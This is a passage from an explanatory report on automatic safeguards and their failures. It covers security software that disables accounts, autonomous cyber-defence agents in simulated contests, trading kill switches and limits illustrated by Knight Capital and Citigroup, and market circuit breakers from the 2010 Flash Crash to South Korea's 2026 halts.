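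High precision does not protect against this, because somebody really is misusing the flagged accounts. The mistake is assuming that disabling them all does less harm than the intruder would. An intruder needs some access to begin with, so the method is more useful for sabotage than for breaking in.

The same article describes an incident in which security staff mistook automatic containment across a company for a spreading attack. They called in senior managers before discovering that Defender was responsible. Cloudflare's engineers also mistook the effects of their own bad file for an attack. In both cases, finding out that their own defence was the cause took time that staff could have spent on the repair.

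Enriquez recommends controls that reflect how much power an account has. Defender lets customers exempt particular accounts and computers, but Microsoft advises against it because exemptions can weaken protection against sophisticated attacks. AvivSharon (2025), in *Automatic attack disruption*, announced a compromise for critical machines that blocks the traffic an attack needs while trying not to disrupt the machine's normal work. Limiting how many accounts the software may disable in an hour without a person's agreement would also help, though it would hold back the response to a real attack on many accounts. Keeping at least one emergency account that the software can't act on seems worth the risk if its owner guards it well.

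### Agents that defend whole networks

Defender chooses from a short list of actions once it has strong evidence. Researchers are also working on agents that would run a network's entire defence, continually deciding what to investigate, isolate or rebuild. Most researchers have used reinforcement learning, in which a program plays through a simulated attack many thousands of times and learns which actions earn a higher score.

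The best-known contests are the CAGE challenges, organised by defence researchers from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In the second, in 2022, agents defended a simulated network of 13 computers, and could only lose points:

| Event | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Attacker controls an ordinary computer | 0.1 per turn |
| Attacker controls a server | 1 per turn |
| Attacker disrupts the main operational server | 10 per turn |
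| Defender wipes and restores a computer | 1 each time |

These penalties determine how many false alarms a winning agent should accept. Suppose 20 turns remain and an attacker may control a server. Leaving an attacker there loses at least 20 points, and restoring the server loses 1. The agent should restore it whenever the chance of an attacker is above 1 in 20. At that threshold, 19 of every 20 restorations would be unnecessary. Microsoft's standard for isolating a computer allows one mistake in 100, and isolation is much easier to undo than wiping a server. An agent could therefore do very well in the contest but wipe servers too often for a real office to tolerate.

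Myles Foley and colleagues reported in 2022 that their agents could reliably defend a simulated 13-computer network against two kinds of automated attacker, one that knew the network's layout and one that had to explore it. In 2025 Sebastián Castro and colleagues put language models into the fourth CAGE challenge, alongside agents trained by reinforcement learning. The language models could explain their choices and needed no long training on that particular network, whereas reinforcement learning requires extensive training and its results are harder to explain or to move to another network.

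*Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called autonomous defence agents "still rudimentary" but said the obstacles could be overcome. It found limits on the complexity of the networks they could observe and on the actions they could take. It predates current language models, which can read unfamiliar logs and write their own tools, so it probably understates what an agent could now do. The Wall Street Journal's *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026), an opinion piece, called for a network of defensive agents that can "react faster than any human". It cited a spying campaign, carried out largely by AI, that Anthropic had used AI to detect and stop, although the attackers had been faster.

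The main reasons simulator results transfer poorly to live networks remain even with more capable models. A contest has a fixed set of computers and a short list of moves, and its attackers follow a few known strategies that an agent can memorise. A company's network changes every day, its records have gaps, and a human attacker who notices the agent's habits can exploit them. The simulator also assigns a penalty to each disruption, but in a real hospital the harm from restarting a server depends on what the doctors are using it for at that moment.

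Microsoft's audit mode could partly solve this problem. An agent could monitor a real network for months and record what it would have done, and staff could then measure false alarms by counting the harmless computers it would have wiped. The test would be much less useful for measuring how well the agent stops attacks, because intruders react to what a defender does and the agent takes no action in audit mode.

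## Do kill switches stop a trading firm's runaway algorithms?

A kill switch can stop a faulty program from trading, but the firm usually can't undo the trades already executed, because somebody else holds the other side of them. In cyber defence, by contrast, an administrator can reconnect a computer that security software has wrongly cut off. People are also slow to stop faulty trading programs, taking between 14 and 45 minutes in the three best-documented failures. Automatic limits acted much sooner where firms had connected them and set them at sensible levels.

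### The controls between a program and the exchange

The trading firm and the exchange both run checks on a program's orders on their way to the market, and the firm's broker may run others. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, describes the main checks.

| Control | What it checks | What happens at the limit | Who acts |
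|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum order size | The size of one order | The system rejects the order | Machine |
| Price tolerance | How far an order's price is from the market price | The system rejects the order | Machine |
| Throttle | How often a program sends or repeats orders | The system blocks more orders | Machine |
| Exposure cap | The firm's holdings plus its waiting orders | The system rejects orders that could breach the cap | Machine |
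| Cancel-on-disconnect | Whether the firm is still connected | The exchange tries to cancel waiting orders | Machine |
| Kill switch | Often nothing, since a person judges | The system blocks new orders and cancels waiting ones | Usually a person |

Firms can set many of these limits as hard blocks, which a trader can't override, or as soft blocks, which only warn.

Size and price checks apply to one order at a time. They catch an order typed with too many zeros, but they are nearly useless against a program that sends a huge number of ordinary-looking orders. An exposure cap works better against such a program, though FIA calls it a "speed bump" because a firm that trades through several systems can't always add up its total position quickly.

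FIA treats the kill switch as a last resort for when other controls have failed, and thinks it may be redundant if those controls are good enough. According to CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a help page for a commercial trading system, the user of a kill switch chooses which orders to cancel, for example those of one account, trader or algorithm, and then has to confirm the request.

Stopping a program halfway can create a new risk. Suppose it buys $50 million of shares and is about to sell index futures to protect against a fall in the market. If the switch stops it before it sells the futures, a 2 percent fall costs the firm $1 million. Some kill switches therefore let through orders that reduce risk. FIA wants cancel-on-disconnect to be optional for a similar reason.

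### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order against the firm by the US markets regulator, the SEC, explains how the router went wrong.

The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signalled to Power Peg when a parent order was complete, and didn't retest Power Peg. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work.

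When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Because it no longer had its counter, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 19,000 trades per order. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

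Knight had some warning. Between 8.01 a.m. and the start of trading at 9.30, its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in PMON, the firm's main risk monitor. But PMON wasn't connected to order entry, so it couldn't stop the orders. It also sent no alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

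A limit on order size would hardly have helped, since the trades averaged about 100 shares each. Knight did limit how far an order's price could be from the market, but not for orders that arrived before the open, as these had. An exposure cap, or a check that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, would have revealed the fault almost immediately.

### How soon a cap would have tripped

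The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, which Knight hadn't linked to any automatic control. Adding the purchases and the sales gives a total position of $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds:

$6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million a second

At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in 0.8 seconds. The table shows what higher caps would have done. It assumes that the position grew steadily from zero, that the cap stopped all further trading, and that Knight lost 6.9 percent of the position, as it did in reality.

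| Cap | Time until it trips | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $0.1 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $500 million | 3.4 minutes | $35 million |
| $1 billion | 6.8 minutes | $69 million |
| None | – | $460 million |

The position probably grew more slowly at first, when only one server was faulty. Even if it initially grew at a tenth of the average rate, it would have reached a $100 million cap within seven minutes. Knight would probably also have lost less per dollar of its position early on, because its own trading hadn't yet moved prices much. By the end, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading in 37 stocks whose prices had moved by over 10 percent.

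The $2 million limit might have been too low for an automatic cap. The account also collected positions from other parts of a very busy firm, so the cap could have halted healthy trading on ordinary days. A $100 million cap would have caused fewer false alarms and still avoided nearly all of the loss.

A manual kill switch would have been less certain to help, because staff couldn't quickly tell where the positions came from and Knight had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Each minute they spent working it out added about $150 million to the position.

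### What the rules require

The US already had a rule against this, SEC Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule (Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). It requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would take the firm past a preset total, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates. The broker must control these limits itself and review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

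The rule began to apply in July 2011, more than a year before Knight's failure. Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met it. But the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate real quotes. It fixed that fault but didn't look more widely. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

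The EU requires a kill switch, which Rule 15c3-5 doesn't mention. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately. *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, says a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the orders at once, though the firm doesn't need a single button connected to every system.

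Cancelling waiting orders wouldn't have been enough at Knight, where the router was making about 1,500 trades a second and would have sent more orders. The regulation separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and managing the positions it leaves. Its most useful provision for a case like Knight's is probably a throttle. After a preset number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off, even if nobody has noticed a fault, and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

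Both rules let each firm set its own limits. This is sensible, since a limit that suits a large bank would be far too loose for a small broker, but it means a firm can have every listed control and still set all the limits too high to be effective.

### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the box for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system prepared to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 orders.

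The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) traces the order through the bank's systems. The trader checked one field to confirm the order's size. Because a data feed was down, that field multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of by the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked about right.

| Control | Did it act alone? | What it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks on single orders | Yes | 58 orders, $248 billion |
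| Pop-up with 711 warnings | No, the trader overrode the soft ones | Nothing more |
| Final confirmation showing $196 billion | No, the trader clicked "OK" | Nothing |
| Rejections for missing data or closed markets | Yes | 7 orders, $7 billion |
| Suspensions once selling had begun | Yes | 242 orders, $163 billion |
| 284 alerts to a monitoring desk | No, the desk didn't escalate them | Nothing |
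| Trader's cancellation | No | The rest |

The automatic controls stopped most of the order, but those that relied on a person stopped nothing until the trader discovered the mistake. The pop-up was particularly bad because it showed 18 warnings at a time and let the trader dismiss the soft ones without scrolling. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the warning about the size of the whole sale was at the bottom of the list and couldn't show the figure because of the missing data.

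The trader saw an unexpected position on a risk screen at 9.07 and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 9.10 and 30 seconds. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes. If it sold at a steady rate, it sold about $350 million of that in the three and a half minutes after the trader saw the position. A European share index fell just over 4 percent during the episode, and Citigroup lost $48 million. A separate monitoring team emailed the desk at 9.31.

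Only 0.3 percent of the $444 billion reached the market as completed sales, but Citigroup still sold 24 times what the trader intended. The controls were only part of the reason the total stayed that low, because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spreads a sale over the whole day. If the trader had chosen to sell immediately, the same controls would have had much less time to suspend orders.

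The missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013. By the time of the error its limit was $4 billion, and it would have cancelled the entire basket. Even that limit is fairly loose, because the same slip on a sale of $500,000 would have created an order for $3.8 billion, which the block would have allowed.

Another control suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Citigroup had raised the limit from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and never reviewed it. The control suspended only eight orders during the sale. Within two weeks of the error, the bank restored the 5 percent limit, added a basket limit in London and cut the maximum for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million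 in May 2024.

### Limits that were too high, or switched off

Later US cases mostly concern smaller versions of the same problem. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a broker whose volume check allowed orders of up to five times a stock's normal daily trading volume. The firm later cut the limit to 30 percent. It also had no system for reviewing traders' decisions to override soft blocks. The exchange fined the firm $85,000 and said that the firm's predecessor had wrongly told regulators in 2023 that it had fixed these faults or was fixing them.

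This appears to be the case in FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*, which dates the weak controls from November 2021 to April 2026 but says that neither TD Securities nor its predecessor, Cowen, had a relevant disciplinary history.

FINRA, which regulates US brokers, fined Morgan Stanley $1 million partly because it had applied a standard limit to several hundred customers without recording why the limit suited them, according to FX News Group's *Morgan Stanley to pay $1M fine for alleged violations of FINRA rules*. FX News Group's *FINRA fines SogoTrade for alleged rule violations* reports a $75,000 fine for a broker that had failed to review its controls every year from 2018 to 2024. A control can also fail because of its own software. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock* describes a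 firm whose check was supposed to pause unusually large orders, but a coding error let one through and the stock's price briefly collapsed.

In the most instructive of these cases, staff turned off a control that was working. On 23 October 2019 the trading firm GTS Securities installed an update that accidentally removed an instruction from some of its orders, leaving them priced far from the market. A hard block rejected the orders, but staff thought the block was malfunctioning and disabled it for the three algorithms concerned. GTS then sent 635 erroneous orders to the market. FX News Group's *FINRA fines GTS Securities for failing to prevent entry of erroneous orders* says that 348 of them traded in full or in part, for just over $1.5 million, before the firm realised its mistake and stopped the rest.

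GTS had no written rules on when staff could disable a control. Requiring a second person to agree might have helped, though that person would have seen the same burst of rejections right after an update and could easily have blamed the block too.

### Kill switches that worked

The closest thing to a detailed account of a successful stop comes from another Citigroup failure, in May 2021. A client's order for a single stock set off a loop in which the bank sent the exchange about 600 orders a second. The exchange noticed at 14.27. Citigroup's technicians asked the trading desk for approval and cancelled the parent order by hand, which stopped the loop by 14.45.

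By then the bank had generated 1,066,493 orders. At 600 a second that takes about 30 minutes, so the loop had probably been running for 12 minutes before the exchange spotted it. The bank generated roughly 650,000 of the orders in the 18 minutes between the discovery and the cancellation. The manual cancellation worked, but an automatic check for duplicates should have stopped the loop much earlier. Citigroup had accidentally disabled that check in January while turning off another control it considered redundant. The staff monitoring the algorithm saw nothing wrong because the disabled check couldn't send them an alert.

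FIA says that risk controls "have proven effective through various volatility events" when firms used them. This is plausible, but FIA represents the industry and gives no cases or numbers. None of the enforcement cases above involves a kill switch that shut down a program that was working properly, although such false alarms must happen.

Firms have little reason to publicise either a kill switch that worked or a false alarm. When a switch works, the loss is small, but describing the event means admitting to embarrassing software faults and could reveal the firm's limits and strategies to competitors. A false alarm mostly hurts the firm itself, through missed trades or an unprotected position, so outsiders don't need to know about it. By contrast, everyone in the market can see when an exchange halts trading in a stock.

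To judge how well kill switches work, outsiders would need to know how often firms use them and how many of those uses were justified. Some firms may not know this themselves. In 2018 Citigroup's internal auditors warned that weaknesses in its electronic trading could leave the bank unable to properly monitor when someone activated a kill switch and when trading resumed.

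## Do automatic trading halts calm a market or unsettle it?

A circuit breaker stops everybody from trading a share, a futures contract or a whole market after the price has moved by a set amount, whereas a kill switch stops only one firm's orders. A five-second pause probably helped to end the US crash of May 2010. A Chinese circuit breaker probably made the falls of January 2016 worse, and it lasted only four trading days. Most other halts are harder to judge because they happen when prices are already moving fast, and nobody can observe how the same day would have gone without them.

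### The US rules

The market-wide circuit breaker compares the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, with its previous close. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) sets out three levels.

| Fall in the index | Before 3.25 p.m. | After 3.25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, once a day | No halt |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, once a day | No halt |
| 20% | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

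The limit up-limit down system sets moving price bands for individual shares. Cboe's *Limit Up/Down FAQ* explains that the bands surround a reference price, the average price of trades over the past five minutes. For shares above $3, the bands extend 5 percent either side for the largest companies and 10 percent for most others, according to the broker StoneX. Cheaper shares have wider bands.

Suppose a large company's shares have averaged $40, so the bands are at $38 and $42. A fund sells heavily and fills every buy order down to $38. The exchanges won't execute a trade at $37.99, so the sellers' lowest offer stays at $38. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise trading in the share pauses for five minutes while traders send in new orders. An auction then sets a new price, perhaps $36.50, and new bands form around it.

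The bands pause trading during sudden drops but not during slower, steady ones. The reference price is a five-minute average, so if a price falls steadily and trades are evenly spaced, it is roughly the price of two and a half minutes ago. The share therefore reaches a 5 percent band only if it falls by about 2 percent a minute or more. A share losing 1 percent a minute could fall by a quarter in half an hour without a pause. This is reasonable for a rule meant to catch errors and brief shortages of buyers, since a steady fall may reflect real bad news.

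### Five seconds in May 2010

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account of 6 May 2010 by staff of the SEC and the US futures regulator. According to that account, a fund company's program began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures), worth about $4.1 billion, at 2.32 p.m. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

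Trading volume can be high even when there are few buyers. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and then resold them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more, according to MacKenzie's *The Five-Second Pause*. The volume they created made the fund's program sell faster.

By 2:45:28 p.m., buy orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. The computer at CME, the Chicago exchange where the E-mini trades, detected that the next trades would move the price too far and paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could enter or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could execute. An auction then restarted trading, the price steadied, and within ten minutes it had returned to its pre-crash level.

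The best evidence that the pause helped is that the price rose while the big seller kept selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the seller's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2.45 and continued until 2.51. It must therefore have sold the other 40,000 or so in about six minutes, more than twice as fast as before. Buyers had come back, and the pause had given them time to do so.

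CME Group (2010) credited its five-second pause with the recovery, though it had an interest in doing so. An official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked, but FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* says the committee's members worried that five seconds might be too short after major news.

*The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) accepts the official explanation of the fall but offers a rival explanation for the recovery. Trade reports for the main fund tracking the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to label them as late, and prices began to recover almost at once. Traders who had pulled out because their data looked wrong may have returned when they could tell which prices were old. The labels appeared shortly after the pause, so one crash isn't enough to tell which caused the recovery,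 and Aldrich and colleagues describe their finding as tentative. The pause still seems the more likely cause, because the E-mini led the fall and began to recover as soon as it reopened.

The pause did not stop individual shares from falling. More than two minutes after the futures had begun to recover, Accenture shares traded at one cent. Many trading firms had stopped their programs, automatically or manually, because the prices looked wrong. This was prudent for each firm, but it left some shares with almost no buyers. Over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

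Halting only some markets may have made the Flash Crash worse. Lee, Cheng and Koh (2011) argue in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”* that circuit breakers tripped at different times in linked markets and drove buyers away. For instance, the New York Stock Exchange had a "go slow" mode for single shares, which probably sent automated orders to other exchanges with fewer buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen's *The Flash Crash* blames a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in different markets together. A pause in one market interrupts that trading, though the five-second pause evidently did little lasting damage.

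### August 2015: more than a thousand halts

On 24 August 2015 US shares opened sharply lower. The New York Stock Exchange opens volatile shares partly by hand, and by 9.35 a.m. it had opened trading in only 38 percent of its S&P 500 companies, according to SEC staff findings reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*.

The delay was a serious problem for exchange-traded funds, each of which holds a basket of shares but trades like a single share. Suppose half of a fund's money is in shares that have opened 8 percent down, and the other half is in shares that haven't opened. The fund has lost 5 percent if the unopened shares turn out to be 2 percent down, but 11 percent if they turn out to be 14 percent down. A cautious trader assumes the larger loss when bidding for the fund, or doesn't bid.

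Fund prices fell below their bands, trading paused, and when it resumed with few buyers, prices often fell below the bands again. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* counts 1,278 halts that day, of which 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each.

ICI, the fund industry's trade body, said the halts worked but the reopenings failed. ICI has an interest in blaming trading rules rather than funds, but an SEC memo gives its account some support. Most of the halts hit securities that had no trade in the opening auction. In those cases the rule used the midpoint between the best buy and sell orders as the reference price. With a bid of $10 and an offer of $50, for example, the reference price would be $30, and a sensible trade at $48 would fall far outside the permitted price bands. From July 2016 the exchanges used the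 previous close instead.

The same morning produced missed halts as well as false alarms. Six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20 percent below their previous close, but trading paused in only one of them. The market-wide breaker did not trip either, because the official index still used Friday's prices for shares that hadn't opened. It showed a fall of 5.2 percent at most, when the main fund tracking it was down 7.8 percent. With live prices, the index would probably have crossed the 7 percent threshold for a 15-minute halt, which might have let the exchange finish opening its shares.

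### China's four-day breaker

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect at the start of 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day.

On Monday 4 January, the index took more than two hours of trading to fall 5 percent. After the halt, it fell another 2 percentage points in less than seven minutes. On Thursday, it fell 5 percent within about 13 minutes of the opening, and the market closed for the day less than two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

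Investors had other reasons to sell, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. Removing the breaker didn't end the slump, as shares rose on the Friday but fell about 5 percent the following Monday. Still, how quickly shares fell after each halt suggests that people were rushing to sell before the market shut.

On 27 October 1997, US stock trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow Jones index fell 350 points. When trading resumed, the index took about 25 minutes to fall another 200 points, reaching the 550-point limit that closed the market. SEC staff found that traders had hurried to finish selling before the second halt.

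### The magnet effect

This rush is called the magnet effect, because the halt seems to pull the price towards it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam published a formal argument for the effect in 1994. A simpler version of his argument is enough to show the feedback.

Suppose a price moves at random, and s is its standard deviation over the time a trader would like to take over a sale. The chance of touching a limit at distance d during that time is roughly

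q = 2 × Φ(−d/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The trader must sell today. Selling at once costs an extra 0.3 percent, because it pushes the price down, and getting stuck behind a halt costs 3 percent. Selling at once therefore makes sense when q is above 10 percent. The table takes s as 1 percent.

| Distance to the limit | Chance of a halt | Expected cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
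|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3% | 0.01% | Sell slowly |
| 2% | 4.6% | 0.14% | Sell slowly |
| 1.64% | 10% | 0.30% | Neither |
| 1% | 32% | 0.95% | Sell at once |
| 0.5% | 62% | 1.85% | Sell at once |

If the traders who switch at 1.64 percent push the price down by another 0.6 points, the chance of a halt triples to about 30 percent. People with less urgent reasons to sell then find it worth hurrying too.

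The result depends heavily on how much a trader loses by being unable to sell during a halt. If a short pause costs the trader only 0.2 percent, selling at once never pays, however close the price is to the limit. The argument therefore implies a strong magnet effect when a halt can close the market until the next day, and little or none before a five-minute auction.

Hui Chen and colleagues built a fuller model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In it, optimists borrow to buy shares and can't reduce their debts while the market is shut, so they sell before the halt. The circuit breaker narrows the day's range of prices but makes prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

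Studies of real markets disagree, partly because the rules differ. In Taiwan, where shares could move at most 7 percent a day, David Cho and colleagues (2003) studied five-minute returns from 1998 and early 1999. Prices clearly sped up as they neared the upper limit, but only weakly near the lower one. Ping-Hung Hsieh and colleagues (2009) also found a magnet effect, in which prices are drawn towards a limit as they approach it. It started nine ticks (the smallest price steps) from the upper limit and four from the lower.

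David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit starts an auction of about five minutes, as the cost argument predicts. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that prices of Shanghai and Shenzhen shares from 2000 to 2011 slowed down as they approached their daily limits, especially when falling. That is harder to reconcile with the cost argument, although a Chinese share at its limit can still trade at the limit price, so a seller isn't necessarily stuck.

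Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath (2019) studied the US single-share trading pauses introduced after the 2010 crash. They found that the pauses tended to break price trends and helped traders find a fair price, but did not calm the market. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased afterwards.

Results for single shares may not apply to whole markets. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market hit by mistaken orders and found that price limits and circuit breakers prevented falls about equally well. It warned that a breaker tied to a market index could behave differently, since traders may rush to sell as the index approaches the trigger. *Critical Market Crashes* noted that France, Switzerland and Israel had strict breakers in 1987 and still suffered some of the largest losses. This is weak evidence against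 breakers, because countries with more volatile markets may be more likely to adopt strict ones.

### Market-wide halts from 2020 to 2026

As the pandemic spread in March 2020, the US market-wide circuit breaker tripped four times in eight trading days. On three of those days it tripped within about five minutes of the opening, including 16 March, when it tripped after about a second. Most of the fall had happened overnight, so traders had little time after the opening to trade before the halt.

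A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members run the circuit breaker or trade under it, so they weren't neutral, but they had better data than outsiders.

In April 2025, after new US tariffs, the S&P 500 fell 4.8 percent one day and 6 percent the next. Neither fall was large enough to trip the market-wide circuit breaker, which measures losses from the previous day's close. In Japan, the Osaka exchange paused trading in Nikkei futures on 7 April, and the Nikkei share index still closed 7.8 percent down.

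South Korea has since provided far more cases. Its breaker stops trading for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, the main share index, falls 8 percent. On 6 November 2026 it tripped for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026). Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026) implies that it had tripped only six times before 2026.

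| Halt | Level that tripped | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| US, 9 March 2020 | 7% | 7.6% |
| US, 12 March 2020 | 7% | 9.5% |
| US, 16 March 2020 | 7% | 12.0% |
| US, 18 March 2020 | 7% | 5.2% |
| South Korea, 4 March 2026 | 8% | 12% |
| South Korea, 9 March 2026 | 8% | 6.0% |

The Korean figures come from MoneyWeek's *Stock market circuit breaker* (2026) and The Financial News' *KOSPI holds the 5,200 level despite circuit breaker* (2026). In four of the six cases, the market closed below the level at which trading had halted. This is weak evidence against circuit breakers, because if halts had no effect and prices then moved at random, at least four of six would close lower about a third of the time. Six cases are too few to reveal a modest effect in either direction.

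South Korea also has a milder curb called a sidecar. When KOSPI 200 futures stay up or down 5 percent for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading for five minutes. *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* (Lee, 2026) reports 43 KOSPI sidecars by late July, compared with 26 in all of 2008. It also reports complaints that prices often kept falling until the full circuit breaker tripped.

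This complaint looks exaggerated. The breaker had tripped eight times by 29 July, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). A sidecar can act only once a day, so at most eight of the 43 sidecars can have come before a full halt. However, some of the others followed sharp rises, and the falls that stopped short of 8 percent might have done so without a sidecar.

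The Korean curbs haven't prevented large swings. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reported that on 6 November the breaker tripped three minutes after the market opened, and a sidecar followed soon after trading resumed. In October the smaller KOSDAQ market triggered both a sidecar and a breaker in one day and closed more than 7 percent down. It rebounded steeply enough the next day to set off a sidecar for rising prices, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026).

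### Halts caused by bad data

On 3 June 2024, a software fault caused the system that distributes prices for New York-listed shares to send out wrong price bands. Trading in about 40 shares paused without good reason. The wrong bands also failed to stop trades in Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares at $185.10, when a share had been worth about $627,000.

The exchange cancelled the extremely cheap trades, but the reopening did more lasting harm. During the pause, customers of Interactive Brokers had ordered Berkshire shares without setting a maximum price, presumably hoping to pay about $185 a share. When trading resumed, the exchange filled some orders at up to $741,971 a share. Interactive Brokers covered much of the cost and lost about $48 million.

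### Crypto, where the automatic response was to sell

Large crypto exchanges let customers trade with borrowed money, and automatically close a position before its losses exceed the customer's deposit. Suppose a trader puts down $10,000 to hold $100,000 of bitcoin. If the price falls 9.5 percent, only $500 of the deposit is left, and the exchange sells the whole position. This protects the exchange and the lender, but the sale pushes the price down, which can trigger forced sales in other accounts.

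On 10 October 2025 President Trump threatened a new 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices collapsed. Exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions within a day, affecting about 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass. Some exchanges ran short of buyers for the failed positions, so they forcibly closed profitable bets on the other side. A trader who had bought bitcoin and bet against it elsewhere for protection could suddenly lose that protection.

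Some of the liquidations on Binance, the largest exchange, were arguably false alarms. Customers had used a digital dollar called USDe as security for their loans. Its price fell to about 65 cents on Binance while staying close to a dollar on other markets. Binance valued the security at the price on its own market, so it closed accounts that would have been safe at the price elsewhere. It later paid about $283 million in compensation and changed how it calculated the value.

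No circuit breaker covered the crypto market as a whole. A halt on one exchange would have left its customers unable to trade while prices moved elsewhere, much as uneven halts disrupted US shares in 2010 and 2015. A slower liquidation program might have helped more, for example one that sold part of each position and waited for buyers before selling the rest.

### What makes a halt more likely to help

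The effect of a halt depends less on its length than on what traders can do during it and what they fear will happen next. CME accepted new orders during its pause and restarted trading with an auction, and traders did not risk being shut out for the day. When China's market reopened after its halt, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would close it for the rest of the day. The US thresholds leave 6 percentage points between the first halt and the second, and another 7 before the market closes for the day.

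The first trigger also has to suit the size of the market's usual daily moves. China's was a 5 percent fall, only about twice the CSI 300's typical daily move of 2.5 percent in 2015. The US trigger, a 7 percent fall, is about seven times a typical daily move in a calm year. A fixed percentage becomes less suitable when a market changes, as South Korea's has, but raising it in a crisis would allow larger falls before trading stops.

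Linked markets should stop and restart together, using up-to-date prices. The US market-wide halt does this for shares and the products based on them, which is probably one reason March 2020 went more smoothly than August 2015. But with a common halt, one bad data feed can stop every market by mistake or prevent a halt that is needed.

Data from South Korea could now help settle how well market-wide halts work. Researchers could compare days when the KOSPI fell just over 8 percent, triggering a halt, with days when it fell a few tenths of a percentage point less and trading continued, since these days would be alike in most other ways. If the index fell faster as it neared 8 percent than it had at 6 or 7, that would also be evidence of a magnet effect.

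## Does a human supervisor prevent the errors?

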